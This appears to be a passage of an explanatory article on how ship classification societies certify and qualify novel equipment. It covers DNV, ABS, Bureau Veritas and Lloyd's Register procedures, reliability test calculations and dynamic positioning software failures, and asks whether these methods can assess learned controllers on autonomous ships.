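# How classification societies qualify novel technology, and whether the method works for learned controllers

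## What is a classification society, and what does its approval mean?

A classification society is a private body that writes technical rules for ships, inspects ships against those rules and certifies those that comply. The trade calls these inspections "surveys", and a ship that passes them is "in class". More than 50 organisations worldwide offer some form of classification, according to *Classification societies* (2022), an information paper from the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS). IACS estimates that its members class over 90 percent of the commercial tonnage in international trade. Its members include Lloyd's Register in Britain, DNV in Norway and the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS).

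Classification societies' rules deal mainly with the strength of the hull and the reliability of propulsion, steering and power generation. When a shipyard or equipment maker proposes something that no rule covers, the societies use a separate procedure called technology qualification, in which they gather evidence to show, with acceptable confidence, that the technology will work within stated limits. Engineers developed the procedure for physical equipment, but societies are now extending it to autonomous ships and to software whose behaviour comes from training on data. The value of such a qualification depends first on what a society's approval means for an ordinary ship.

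### Origin in marine insurance

Classification began as a service to insurers. An eighteenth-century underwriter who wanted to know a ship's condition had to inspect it himself or trust second-hand reports. In 1760, a group that met at Edward Lloyd's coffee house in London formed a society to inspect ships. The earliest surviving register, from 1764, lists 4,118 ships, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The Lloyd's Register Origin Story*, and grades each ship's hull and equipment. Subscriptions to the register paid for the surveyors, according to Lloyd's Register, whereas today the yard or owner seeking the certificate pays the society. Societies have also mostly replaced grades with a decision on whether a ship meets their rules.

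### Who is responsible for what

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, draws up the conventions that set minimum standards worldwide. The main safety convention is the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS). The state whose flag a ship flies, called the flag state, is responsible for enforcing the conventions. IMO's *Surveys, Verifications and Certification* traces that duty to the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which requires the flag state to ensure that a qualified surveyor examines each ship before registration and at intervals afterwards. The government authority that carries out this duty is the flag administration.

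IACS points out that many flag states lack the technical experience, staff or global reach to survey every ship themselves. SOLAS therefore lets them delegate the work to a recognised organisation, usually a classification society. The flag state remains responsible. The SOLAS regulation on surveys, as reproduced in South Africa's *Merchant Shipping Act, 1951* on acts.co.za, requires it to "fully guarantee the completeness and efficiency of the inspection and survey". IMO's *Code for Recognized Organizations (RO Code)* (2013) adds that a flag state may not authorise an organisation to do work beyond its capabilities. A flag state that delegates the survey of a ship with machine learning on the bridge therefore has to judge whether the society understands machine learning.

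A society thus has two jobs on the same ship. As a private body, it checks the ship against its own rules and issues a class certificate. As a recognised organisation, it checks the ship against the conventions and issues a statutory certificate on behalf of the state. In *Applying Criteria for Recognised Organisations's Responsibility*, the Indian Ocean MOU, a regional group of port authorities, calls for a careful distinction between the two roles.

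Classification and statutory certification are hard to separate in practice. SOLAS requires ships to meet the structural, mechanical and electrical requirements of a recognised society, or national standards that are equally safe. The European Union's *Directive 2009/15/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) places a similar duty on member states. Private rules thus acquire legal force even though no legislature wrote them. One survey can also count for both purposes. When a society suspends or withdraws class, the flag administration generally invalidates the statutory certificates for construction and equipment.

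IACS's *Classification Societies in a Nutshell* (2022) names underwriters, shipping financiers and charterers among those who rely on class. This is the societies' own account of their importance, but their procedures are consistent with it. When a society suspends a ship's class, it publishes the suspension and tells the ship's underwriters if they ask. Prospective buyers can also look up the ship's status.

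### From approval in principle to statutory certificate

In a press release about an autonomous ship, "class approval" can mean any of several documents, which differ considerably in what the classification society has examined.

Approval in principle comes earliest, when the ship may exist only as drawings, and commits the society to the least. It means that the society sees no obstacle to approving the concept later, but it does not permit anyone to operate anything. ABS's *Approval in Principle and Novel Concept Classification* (2017) describes one society's process. ABS engineers evaluate the concept, carry out a concept-level risk assessment, and confirm that the proposal complies with the intent of the most applicable rules, subject to a list of conditions. The conditions go into a road map of the work the client must still complete to obtain final class approval. ABS also says the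 approval document helps the client demonstrate feasibility to project partners and regulators, which probably explains why companies are keen to announce these approvals.

Type approval and product certification both concern equipment. According to DNV's *Certification of materials and components*, a type approval confirms that a product's design meets class rules, based on tests, a design assessment and a document review. It suits products made in series. A product certificate covers one delivered unit, so a hundred identical steering computers could share one type approval and still need a hundred product certificates. To certify a control system, the society assesses the maker's documents, sends a surveyor to witness tests at the factory, and issues the certificate if the system complies. DNV's *Alternative certification process for control and monitoring systems* notes that the conventional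 process requires tests on the actual hardware and software intended for the ship, so the maker has to finish the system before the surveyor arrives.

A class certificate covers the whole ship. Before issuing one, the society reviews the plans, and its surveyors visit the yard and the makers of key components and attend the sea trials. The certificate carries class notations, which are labels for the sets of requirements the ship meets. Some notations record the type of ship or the waters it may work in. Others, including those for autonomy, are voluntary. Fuhrmann (2026), in *Who Rules the Future?*, quotes Patrick Ryan, the chief technology officer of ABS, who claims that ABS was the first society to offer notations for autonomous and remote-control functions. The value of a notation depends on its requirements, which a reader has to look up.

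Only statutory certificates carry the authority of a state. The flag administration, or a classification society acting on its behalf, issues them under international conventions, and a ship trading internationally must have the relevant ones on board. An autonomous ship could hold an approval in principle, a type-approved navigation system and an autonomy notation, and still have no legal permission to sail without a crew.

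Even with a full class certificate, the society attests only that the ship complies with the society's own published rules. IACS denies that the certificate is a "warranty of safety, fitness for purpose or seaworthiness of the ship". It is less careful in its shorter leaflet for the general public, where it credits the societies with enough experience to "guarantee that ships sailing on our oceans today are safe". The European Union defines a class certificate as one "certifying the fitness of a ship for a particular use or service", though it adds that the society judges fitness by its own rules.

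The narrow wording is the better guide because it matches what surveyors do. After delivery, a ship goes through a five-year cycle, with a survey every year, a more thorough one about halfway through, and a renewal survey at the end that may take weeks. An annual survey can take just a few hours. The surveyor examines a sample of the structure and machinery, chosen from experience of where ships corrode and crack. The society does not control how the owner runs or maintains the ship between surveys.

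### Why ordinary rules do not reach new technology

This limited promise is still useful because a ship that complies with the rules resembles many ships that have survived. IACS explains that a society typically develops its rules from research and from its experience of classing many types of ship over many years. University of Oxford's *The "A1" Reputation of the Lloyd's Register of Shipping* describes the society's nineteenth-century rules for wooden ships as the product of a reasonably rigorous statistical analysis of what had worked and what had sunk. If a builder departed from those rules, the society listed the ship as "experimental", which made insurers nervous.

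Iron and steel showed the weakness of the arrangement. The first two iron ships entered the register in 1838, marked "experimental". In 1863 the society's committee refused to class a steel-hulled ship because its surveyors thought the metal "of a hard, brittle and untrustworthy character". It began to class steel hulls in 1867, by which time a rival register in Liverpool was competing for the business. The committee had some reason to be cautious, because a rule for plate thickness is based on how earlier plates performed, and there were hardly any earlier steel ships to learn from. ABS similarly describes today's new technologies as having no service history in the proposed application or environment.

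Autonomous ships raise a further difficulty because the existing rules assume a crew. Classification assumes that competent people load, operate and maintain the ship. IACS explains that the number and qualifications of the crew generally fall outside the scope of classification, as does the ship's manoeuvring performance. IMO built its conventions on the same assumption, as it acknowledges in the preamble to its non-mandatory *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*. Societies never had to approve a machine for deciding when to turn for another vessel, because an officer licensed by a state made that decision. Class rules therefore reflect no accumulated experience with the job that such software takes over.

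According to Fuhrmann, societies built their traditional rules around deterministic systems, which they could test against known criteria, whereas decisions by artificial intelligence are probabilistic. "Probabilistic" is a little loose, because many trained systems always give the same answer to the same camera image. But engineers usually cannot work out from the design what answer a system will give for an image nobody has tried.

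### Learned components and learned controllers

Suppose a small cargo ship is under way at dusk with nobody at the wheel, and a ferry is crossing ahead from the right. The ship's software must first find the ferry in the camera and radar data and estimate its distance, course and speed. This step is called perception. The next step, planning, is to choose a manoeuvre. The international regulations for preventing collisions at sea (COLREGs) normally require a power-driven ship to keep clear of another crossing from its starboard (right-hand) side, so a sensible choice would be to turn to starboard and pass behind the ferry. The last step, control, is to work out how far to move the rudder to reach the new heading and hold it.

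The MASS Code divides the work similarly, into situational awareness, collision and grounding avoidance, and route execution and monitoring, with voyage planning as a separate task. Its term "control action" can mislead, because IMO uses it for everything from acquiring information to carrying out a decision, which includes all three of the cargo ship's tasks.

Engineers can write the software for any of these tasks by hand, or they can train it. Perception is the obvious candidate for training, because it is very hard to write explicit rules for recognizing a ferry in every light and every sea. Either approach can work for planning. Rudder control has the least to gain from training, because autopilots have held ships on course with conventional feedback formulas for about a century. A developer can also train a single program to turn sensor data directly into rudder commands, but then the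 three tasks have no separate software for an assessor to test.

A learned component is any part of a system whose behaviour developers set by training on data. A learned controller is a learned component that chooses actions, such as course and speed. If the cargo ship has a trained ferry detector and a hand-written planner, it has a learned component but no learned controller. An assessor can read the planner's code and check that it gives way whenever the detector reports a ferry to starboard, but if the detector misses the ferry, even a correct planner will hold its course. Once the developer trains the planner as well, the ship has a learned controller, and reading the code is no longer enough to confirm that the planner will give way.

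Most learned components of this kind are neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function made of layers of simple units. Adjustable numbers called weights set how strongly each unit affects the next. In a common form of training, a computer runs the network on labelled examples, such as thousands of photographs of ships, and gradually changes the weights until the outputs match the labels.

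Labelled examples suit a detector better than a planner, because there is often no single right manoeuvre to put on the label. Reinforcement learning instead trains software by trial and error. The software tries actions, usually in a simulator, and a scoring formula rewards good results, such as keeping a safe distance, and penalises bad ones. Training then makes high-scoring actions more likely, without anyone specifying the right manoeuvre.

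Before anyone can assess a learned controller, the developer has to state what it is for and where it will work. The concept of operations is a document describing what a ship or system will do, where, and with which people on board or ashore. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which one system is designed to work. For example, the maker of a ferry detector might limit its domain to daylight with visibility of more than two nautical miles.

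## How does a society qualify equipment that no rule covers?

Offshore oil companies needed such statements of purpose and limits well before anyone trained software to steer a ship. A company that wanted to put a new kind of valve on the seabed had no rule to design it to, and could not easily bring the valve back up if it failed. In September 2001 DNV published a general procedure for such cases, DNV-RP-A203. RP stands for "recommended practice", so the procedure is binding only if a contract or a regulator makes it so. The standards catalogue GlobalSpec lists further editions from 2011, 2012 and 2013, and the edition on offer from DNV (2019) includes amendments from 2021.

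DNV intends the procedure for technology whose failure could endanger life, property or the environment, or cost a great deal of money. According to GlobalSpec's summary of the 2012 edition, a system of proven parts may count as new if engineers assemble them in a novel way, and a proven device counts as new in a new environment. An appendix to that edition covers computer software.

### The six steps of DNV-RP-A203

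*Additive manufacturing* (2017), published when DNV was called DNV GL, applies the procedure to 3D-printed metal parts for pressure equipment. A printed valve body, for example, can have exactly the same shape as a cast one and still break in a different way.

Whoever leads the qualification, usually the developer, begins with the qualification basis, a document that states what the technology must do, in what environment, for how long and how reliably. For the valve body, it would give the pressure, the temperature range, the fluid, the years of service and the acceptable probability of a leak. The team judges all later evidence against these figures, so an undemanding basis makes qualification easy. DNV GL points out that a technology that meets its basis may be fit for use or may only have reached a development milestone, depending on what the basis required. A buyer therefore needs to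 see the basis as well as the certificate to know which applies.

Next, in the technology assessment, the team divides the technology into elements and rates the novelty of each by how well proven the element is and how much experience anyone has of this application. DNV combines the two criteria in a table.

| Experience of the application | Proven technology | Limited field history | New or unproven technology |
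|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Limited knowledge | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| New | 3 | 4 | 4 |

An element in category 1 brings no new technical uncertainty, and engineers handle it with ordinary design methods. Category 2 covers new uncertainties, category 3 new challenges, and category 4 demanding new challenges. Engineers study elements in these three categories more closely. DNV GL puts printed pressure equipment in category 3 or 4. This sorting lets engineers spend less effort on well-understood parts, but a new element can disrupt a familiar one next to it, so DNV GL recommends at least a simplified assessment of every subsystem.

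The method then depends mostly on the threat assessment. The team lists each novel element's failure modes, which are the ways it can stop doing what it should, such as a valve sticking open or a casing cracking. For each failure mode, the team looks for the physical cause and estimates the likelihood and the harm. For printed metal, DNV GL's examples include pores inside the material, stresses left over from printing, and corrosion where the alloy is uneven. The metal's properties can also vary between builds or within the same part. The team records the risks in a register. If it decides not to pursue a risk, it must cite a standard, an accepted practice or some evidence there to show that the risk is already covered.

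According to DNV, the procedure aims to ensure that the failure modes and the qualification activities are "relevant and complete". A team can check relevance one item at a time. Completeness is much harder to check, because the later steps address only the failure modes on the register, and a test will reveal a missing one only by luck. In practice, completeness depends on who takes part in the work. A DNV engineer named Bratfos told the Norwegian engineering magazine Teknisk Ukeblad that the team must represent every technical field, and that it should in principle investigate all failure modes, then rank them by risk and address the important ones.

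The team turns the register into a qualification plan. For each failure mode the team still has to address, the plan specifies what evidence they will produce, why that evidence would be enough, and what result counts as a pass. Setting the pass mark in advance makes it harder to explain away a disappointing result. For the valve body, the plan might combine sensors that monitor the metal during printing, computer models of its internal structure, and pressure tests on finished parts.

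The team carries out the plan and collects test reports, calculations and records of earlier experience. DNV offers clients an independent witness for the tests (*Technology qualification for energy*). In the performance assessment, the team compares this evidence with the qualification basis and the pass marks. It can then deploy the technology, redesign it and continue, or cancel it. The team records its conclusions in a qualification report, which must be detailed enough for an outsider to check them.

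Most technologies go through these steps more than once. A test may expose a failure mode that nobody had listed, or show that a requirement was unrealistic, and the team then revises the design or the basis and repeats the steps that follow. Under Offshore Norge's *Recommended practice for Qualification of new technology and barrier elements* (2022), which covers equipment for plugging disused oil wells, companies repeat the sequence at each level of technical readiness. Developers also start again after later modifications, though with less to do. DNV advertises faster requalification after modifications, or for new operating conditions, as one of the benefits of the procedure. The saving is plausible for hardware, because the register and the plan record which evidence supports which claim, and replacing the valve's seal does not weaken the casing.

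The developer or the buyer decides whether to keep funding the work, while the society decides only whether to support the results with a signed statement. It can issue a statement of feasibility once the threat assessment has found no prohibitive obstacle, an endorsement once it agrees that the plan is workable, and a technology certificate at the end. Teknisk Ukeblad reports that suppliers can also run the qualification without the society, since the procedure is not tied to any DNV service. A brochure's claim that a product is "qualified to DNV-RP-A203" may therefore rest only on the maker's own judgement. A buyer can check whether DNV reviewed the evidence by asking for the signed statement.

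### How the other societies' procedures differ

ABS's *New Technology Qualification Cutsheet* (2018) divides the society's procedure into five stages of development: feasibility, concept verification, prototype validation, system integration and operation. *Applying a Standardization Process to Innovation* (2025), a set of teaching slides from ABS and Webb Institute, an American college of naval architecture, explains what happens in each. The client keeps a document of system requirements up to date throughout, and at every stage engineers evaluate the design and revise the risk assessment.

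The feasibility stage starts with little more than goals and a rough design. Concept verification adds detailed engineering and model tests. During prototype validation, the maker tests a prototype under realistic loads and completes the manufacturing plan, after which ABS may type-approve the product. System integration adds the surrounding equipment, and a surveyor watches the tests. ABS can issue a "statement of maturity" after each stage, which the slides describe as a way for vendors to gain an advantage with customers and investors.

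DNV's six steps end with the performance assessment and include nothing like ABS's operational stage. During operation, ABS wants the critical assumptions from the earlier stages monitored, to confirm that experience does not disprove them. This is a strength, because a qualification always rests on some guesses about loads, temperatures or maintenance, and service is often the first chance to check them.

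ABS also distinguishes four kinds of novelty. Its *Novel Concepts and New Technologies* lists existing designs that push the limits of current practice, existing designs in new applications, new designs in existing applications, and new designs in new applications. These categories resemble those in DNV's table, but ABS uses them to describe a technology, whereas DNV derives a score from them. ABS has moved its qualification procedure into its rules for ships, and a July 2025 rule notice places it in Part 1D, alongside the procedure for novel concepts. ABS's *AIP Novel Concept Cutsheet* warns that qualifying a technology will not by itself satisfy the class requirements for the ship around it, which leaves further work for the shipowner.

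The French society Bureau Veritas sets out four steps in *Risk Based Qualification of New Technology* (NI 525, 2020). It treats failure analysis as part of the technology assessment, and the final review as part of carrying out the plan. The applicant and the society first agree on the scope, then the applicant writes the assessment report and the society endorses the plan. If the technology departs from an international convention such as SOLAS, the applicant must also satisfy the flag administration.

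Bureau Veritas specifies how much work each rating requires more explicitly than DNV GL's summary does. Its novelty scale runs from 0 to 3. An element rated 0 needs no qualification, one rated 1 needs engineering studies, one rated 2 needs tests as well, and one rated 3 needs a combination of different tests and studies. The society separately scores each failure from 1 to 5 for frequency and from 1 to 5 for severity, then uses a table to convert the two scores into a criticality level from C1 to C5. At C1 it only reviews the manufacturer's certificate, while at C5 it calls for several assessment techniques that together give a very high level of confidence.

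The frequency score is the weak point, because a new technology has no failure history to support it. Suppose a failure could kill many people, but the team expects it less than once in 10,000 years. Bureau Veritas's table rates it C3, "moderately critical", for which the recommended scrutiny is only somewhat stricter than for equipment of low criticality. That rating depends on the frequency estimate, which the society accepts from databases, contractors, operators and the manufacturer. Bureau Veritas partly compensates for the missing history by placing a complex item with new design techniques and many external interfaces in the highest frequency class.

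Bureau Veritas also lists 32 typical failure modes for teams to consider, from "fails to open" to "erratic operation", with a final entry for anything else. An appendix describes a common technique, failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA), in which engineers examine each component of a system and work out what would follow from each possible failure. The technique treats each failure as independent, apart from its knock-on effects, so it can miss an accident that needs two unrelated faults at once. The society accepts other methods, including fault trees, which engineers use to study such combinations.

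Many of these procedures rely on technology readiness levels, a numbered scale that tracks a technology's progress from idea to regular use. Bureau Veritas gives an example with nine levels. At level 1, researchers have stated the basic principles. By level 4 a prototype has passed reliability tests in a laboratory, by level 7 the system is installed and commissioned, and at level 9 it has operated "for a sufficient length of time" over its full range of conditions. The society does not say how long is sufficient. A readiness level therefore records what a developer has done with a technology, but gives little information about how often it will fail.

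A component's readiness level also does not carry over automatically to the system that contains it. Bureau Veritas suggests multiplying the level by a factor that reflects how well engineers understand the connections between components. In its example, the factor is one half when they have only characterised an interface and rises to one when the integration is proven. A pump that already operates elsewhere at level 8 would drop to level 4 on a ship where engineers have characterised its connections but not tested them. The formula is arbitrary, as the society more or less concedes by calling it an example, but it does prevent a developer from declaring a system proven just because its parts are.

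The Net Zero Technology Centre, a British energy research organisation, finds that the major guidance documents all start from the qualification basis but vary considerably in how they assess maturity. Two societies could therefore agree on what a device must do but disagree on how ready it is. The Centre adds that readiness levels typically suit technologies that follow a conventional path from concept to prototype.

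Lloyd's Register's *Guidance Notes for Technology Qualification* defines qualification as providing "evidence and arguments to support claims" about the technology. The arguments are needed because test reports alone do not show why the tests were the right ones. DNV GL has a similar requirement in the qualification plan, which must trace each piece of evidence back to a claim, but Lloyd's Register makes it part of the definition. The Lloyd's Register process has three stages, called verification, validation and performance review. The society issues a statement of feasibility during validation, before the client carries out the main tests, and the performance review covers results from the field.

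The Lloyd's Register notes follow an international specification for wave and tidal power, which is described in iTeh Standards' *IEC TS 62600-4:2020*. For most of the notes' first decade, engineers used them outside shipping. Lloyd's Register's *Qualifying innovation in maritime* identifies an ammonia-to-power system from the American company Amogy as the project that caught the attention of the society's marine managers. Lloyd's Register's *Technology qualification* now lists unmanned surface vehicles among the uses.

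Qualification can be slow and costly under any of these procedures. DNV GL calls it "elaborate, detailed and expensive". Bureau Veritas gives developers a scale for comparing candidate technologies, with the top ratings for qualifications that take more than 18 months or cost over a million euros.

### Why a few tests can be enough for hardware

Bureau Veritas acknowledges that testing a product for its whole expected life is often impossible. It considers repeated long-term testing in the real environment generally the most efficient method, but says practical and financial limits often rule it out. It leaves the number of tests to the qualification plan. Engineers still trust much equipment after modest testing, and they have good reasons to do so.

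Engineers usually know how a material fails. Metal cracks under repeated loads, corrodes in salt water and wears where surfaces rub, and engineers have formulas for how fast these things happen. When they test a valve body, they are mostly checking a prediction, so a few results that agree with it are stronger evidence than they would be without a theory. Bureau Veritas cautions that such predictions simplify the physics or chemistry, and that engineers sometimes have to recalibrate them with tests for a new application.

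Safety margins absorb some of the remaining error. If the designer makes the valve body strong enough for twice its working pressure, overestimating its strength by 10 percent does no harm.

Hardware also tends to behave smoothly between the points that engineers test. A valve body that holds at 100 bar and at 200 bar will hold at 150, so engineers can concentrate their tests on the extremes of the operating range. There are exceptions, such as a shaft that vibrates violently at a particular speed, but engineers know from the physics where to look for them.

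Test results from one prototype can also apply to later units, provided the factory makes them all alike. Even hardware may not meet this condition. DNV GL lists a lack of reproducibility among the obstacles to certifying printed metal parts, and explains that engineers cannot assess their risks from large-volume production history as they can with conventional parts. Bureau Veritas warns more generally that a change in the manufacturing process may require a new qualification.

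The value of this background knowledge shows up in a simple calculation. Suppose that a buyer wants a component to have a 99 percent chance of surviving its service life, and that the maker tests several copies for one service life each and allows no failures. If R is the reliability of each copy, the chance that all n copies pass is R multiplied by itself n times. The maker wants n to be large enough that a component with a reliability of only 99 percent, or worse, would have at most a 10 percent chance of passing. Engineers call this showing 99 percent reliability at 90 percent confidence. With C for the confidence, the number of tests is

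n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R) = ln(0.10) / ln(0.99) = 229.1

which rounds up to 230. The demand grows quickly with the target. For 90 percent reliability at the same confidence, 22 tests are enough, but for 99.9 percent the maker needs 2,302.

Few makers of ship machinery could afford to test 230 copies. Bureau Veritas notes that gathering statistics from repeated tests is an option only for components that are cheap or made in large series. But if the maker knows that the component fails by wearing out, it can test fewer copies for longer. Engineers often model lifetimes with the Weibull distribution, in which a number called the shape describes how the risk of failure changes with age. With a shape of 1, an old component is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. With a shape of 2, the risk rises in proportion to age.

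The chance of surviving k service lives is then R^(k^shape). For a test of three service lives and a shape of 2, the exponent is 3², or 9, so each successful test counts as much as nine tests of one service life. Dividing 229.1 by 9 gives 25.5, so 26 tests are enough. Other shapes give very different numbers of tests for the same test length.

| Assumed shape | How the risk of failure changes with age | Copies to test for three service lives |
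|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Falls, as defective copies fail early | 133 |
| 1 | Stays constant | 77 |
| 2 | Rises in proportion to age | 26 |
| 3 | Rises with the square of age | 9 |

The saving comes from the assumed physics. Twenty-six tests without a failure give no information about the shape, because there are no failure times to compare. The maker has to get the shape from another source, such as earlier tests that ran similar components until they broke. If the maker assumes a shape of 2 and the true shape is 1, the same 26 successes support a reliability of only about 97.1 percent, and the risk of failure could be nearly three times what the maker claims.

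Accelerated tests depend on physics in the same way. Bureau Veritas has engineers define the environment, identify how the material degrades in it, choose a factor such as heat or load that speeds it up, and decide what to measure. They must do this before they can work out how many hours in a hot chamber represent a year at sea. The conversion is invalid if the heat causes a kind of damage that would never occur in service, or fails to cause the kind that would.

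### The service record

There is little evidence on how reliably equipment qualified this way performs in service. DNV's *Technology qualification* reports that the society has used its procedure to qualify more than 120 technologies, from safety valves for oil wells to tidal energy systems, but not how many of them later failed. Even if all 120 had worked and could be treated as comparable trials, the formula above would support a success rate of only about 98 percent at 90 percent confidence.

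The trade press mostly covers awards and new projects. MarineLink's *DNV Awards Certificates for Fortescue’s Dual-fueled Ammonia-powered Vessel* is typical, and MarineLink has also reported that ABS is qualifying a system for storing ammonia on the seabed. Societies usually issue certificates of this kind before the equipment has much service history.

One apparent success is the gas compression station on the seabed at the Åsgard field off Norway. The operator, Statoil (now Equinor), spent years qualifying the equipment, including long test runs on shore, before the station started up in 2015. It has since run with very little downtime. Much of this reliability is probably due to the operator's testing, which few shipowners could match, so the case is better evidence for the general approach than for any society's certificate.

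Podded propulsors had a worse start. A pod hangs beneath the stern, contains an electric motor that drives the propeller directly, and turns to steer the ship. In the early 2000s several cruise ships with Mermaid pods, made by Rolls-Royce and Alstom, suffered repeated bearing failures, and their owners had to cancel cruises for repairs. The liner *Queen Mary 2*, which is classed by Lloyd's Register, also had trouble with its Mermaid pods. In 2011 a Miami jury awarded the ship's owner, Carnival, about $24 million from Rolls-Royce.

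The first Mermaid pods entered service in 2000, the year before DNV published its procedure, DNV-RP-A203. Their failures are therefore evidence against the way novel machinery was approved at the time, but they do not directly test the procedure. Bearings are among the most familiar parts in engineering, but DNV's table places a proven part in a new application in category 3. A team following the procedure should therefore at least have singled out the bearings for closer study, though it might still have predicted the loads incorrectly.

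No society appears to have published a measurement of how often qualified technology fails in service. Operators hold most of the failure data and have commercial reasons to keep it private. A failure rate would also miss part of the benefit, because it would not count the bad designs that the procedure persuaded developers to abandon. A fair study would have to follow those abandoned projects too, and compare qualified equipment with similar equipment that had not gone through the procedure.

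## What did societies learn from certifying ordinary control software?

Societies have certified hand-written control software for decades. Software does not crack, corrode or wear out, so engineers cannot use physics to justify trusting it after a few tests, as they can with a valve. The closest precedent for a learned controller is dynamic positioning (DP), in which computers hold a vessel in place with its thrusters.

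Drilling ships, diving vessels and shuttle tankers use dynamic positioning (DP) where anchors would be impractical. The DP computer estimates the vessel's position from satellite receivers, acoustic beacons and other references, compares it with the position the operator has set, and calculates how hard each thruster should push. An error may cause the vessel to hit an oil platform or drift away from the divers working below it. An operator watches the console and can take over by hand.

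### Equipment classes and trials

IMO's *Guidelines for vessels and units with dynamic positioning (DP) systems* (2017) define three equipment classes by the effect of a single fault. A class 1 vessel may lose position after one fault. A class 2 vessel must hold position after a fault in any active component, such as a generator, a thruster or a data network. A class 3 vessel must also hold position after the failure of a pipe or cable, or a fire or flood in any one compartment. The vessel's operator and customer normally choose the class for each job based on the consequences of losing position.

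Designers reach the higher classes mainly by duplicating equipment. Class 2 requires at least two computers, with automatic transfer of control if one fails. It also requires at least three position references, which must not all work on the same principle. Class 3 adds a backup computer behind a fire-resistant division. In both classes, the software must keep checking whether the vessel could hold its position in the current weather after the worst single failure, and raise an alarm if it could not.

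Engineers check that the duplication works with a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which is FMECA without the criticality ratings. The analysis should confirm that no single failure in the power, thruster or control systems would make the vessel lose its position. The engineers then test this in proving trials at sea by deliberately causing failures. The flag administration, or a recognised organisation acting for it, issues an acceptance document that is valid for up to five years.

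IMO also calls for annual tests of all important systems and a complete test at least every five years. Some owners instead tested a fixed percentage of the programme each year. In 2020 IMCA, the International Marine Contractors Association, told them this did not comply. An owner may test some components once in five years, but only if the proving trials have already verified how they fail.

IMO says much less about software. One sentence asks developers to produce it "in accordance with an appropriate international quality standard".

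### Why the analysis missed software faults

*Computer-based systems on ships and offshore vessels* (Skjetne and Sørensen, 2004) collected cases in which DP systems failed despite these checks. Skjetne and Sørensen both worked for Marine Cybernetics, a Norwegian company that was starting to sell software tests, so they had a commercial interest in finding the existing checks inadequate. However, they took many of the cases from anonymous reports that vessel operators had sent to IMCA.

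In one case, a vessel was passing a pipe to a platform when the display on its first DP computer crashed. The computer was still holding the vessel in place, so control did not transfer automatically to the second. When the operator forced the transfer and opened a screen called the "Motion Page", the second computer crashed too. The crew moved the vessel clear by hand. In IMCA's words, "hardware is redundant but the software is not". A second computer protects against a broken circuit board because two boards rarely break at once, but two copies of the same program contain the same mistakes.

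A drilling ship lost its position references because of a setting in its dynamic positioning (DP) computer, although no part was broken. The computer predicted where the ship should be and rejected any measurement that differed too much from the prediction. Someone had narrowed the acceptance limits, following an earlier recommendation, so when a series of large waves pushed the ship sideways, the computer rejected all the references at once.

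An undated comparison by the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) explains why an FMEA would miss such a case. An FMEA is good for checking that a system matches its requirements, but it does not cover software and cannot show whether the requirements are safe. *Development of functional safety requirements for DP-driven servicing of wind turbines* (Puisa, Bolbot and Ihle, 2019) likewise finds that an FMEA helps designers build in redundancy but does little to prevent glitches in control software.

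Sea trials were too limited to fill the gap. According to Skjetne and Sørensen, they were usually the first and only test of the complete software on a moving ship before the owner took delivery. Testers could try only some of the functions, usually in calm weather, and were often engineers from the yard and the supplier rather than the ship's future crew. Programmers also tended to finish late, so testing went on until the ship had to leave the yard, and often continued in service.

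Sometimes the FMEA missed a fault that it should have caught. *Warning to offshore industry on blocking of data communications* (2013), from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes a class 2 vessel that drifted off position while its divers were under water. A single fault had probably blocked both of its data networks. A module connected to both could block them by transmitting continuously. The analysts had presumably considered a module going silent, which the second network would have covered.

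Engineers can extend the analysis to software. The trade magazine Drilling Contractor describes a version that turned up 224 additional failure modes in the controls of blowout preventers, the valves that seal an oil well in an emergency. The magazine warns that participants are often tempted to rate a software failure as unlikely because they assume later tests will catch it.

### Testing against a simulated ship

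Skjetne and Sørensen estimated the direct cost of such failures in the North Sea at very roughly 50 to 100 million Norwegian kroner a year, which gave oil companies a reason to pay for better tests. In 2003 and 2004, Marine Cybernetics worked with DNV, oil companies and equipment makers to develop a service based on hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) testing. In *Hardware-in-the-loop testing of marine control systems*, Skjetne and Egeland (2006) proposed using HIL testing for certification.

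In a HIL test, engineers connect the real control computer to a simulator instead of a ship. The simulator calculates how the vessel would move under the thrust the computer commands, and sends back the readings the vessel's sensors would give. The tester can simulate a drifting satellite signal, a stuck thruster, a storm, or all three together, without endangering anyone. Equinor (2004), then called Statoil, reported that a test took about a day and could take place before the system went on board. A DP simulator needs to reproduce only the vessel, its equipment and the weather, which is easier than simulating encounters with other ships.

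DNV's *HIL Testing for Offshore Systems* reports more than 14,000 issues in more than 500 control systems tested since 2002, or about 28 per system. The total covers cranes and drilling equipment as well as DP. DNV sells the tests and does not say how many of the issues were dangerous. The makers might have found some of them later anyway, since HIL tests often happen early in a project. Still, if only one issue in 28 was serious, there was an average of one serious fault per system. The count does not show how many faults the tests missed.

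DNV's *HIL testing* explains that testers treat the control system as a black box and do not need its code. To tell a correct response from a wrong one, they need a description of what the system is supposed to do.

### What the incident figures show

IMCA has collected reports of DP failures for more than thirty years. The figures below come from Skjetne and Sørensen for 2000 and 2001, IMCA (2012) for 2010, OE Digital's *DP incidents still under-reported* for 2014, and IMCA's *News in brief from the DP Committee* (2025) for 2025.

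| Year | Reports counted | Computers as main cause |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 36 major losses of position | 19% |
| 2001 | 21 major losses of position | 33% |
| 2010 | 56 incidents | 11% |
| 2014 | 71 incidents | 18% |
| 2025, to mid-December | 227 events, including near misses | 15% |

The share rose between 2000 and 2001 because other causes became less common, while the number of incidents stayed at about seven. The later rows are not directly comparable with the earlier ones or with each other. For example, only 67 of the 227 events in 2025 counted as incidents.

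"Computers" is also an imperfect stand-in for software, because it includes hardware faults and some software faults may appear under other headings. For example, an analyst could reasonably have put the drilling ship's case under position references. The figures do not show how many hours vessels spent on DP, and IMCA's *Event analysis reveals common causes of DP failure* (2024) acknowledges that many events go unreported, so nobody can tell from these numbers whether HIL testing made DP safer. They do show that computers were still a common cause of trouble two decades after HIL testing was introduced.

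### From the DNV appendix to a common rule

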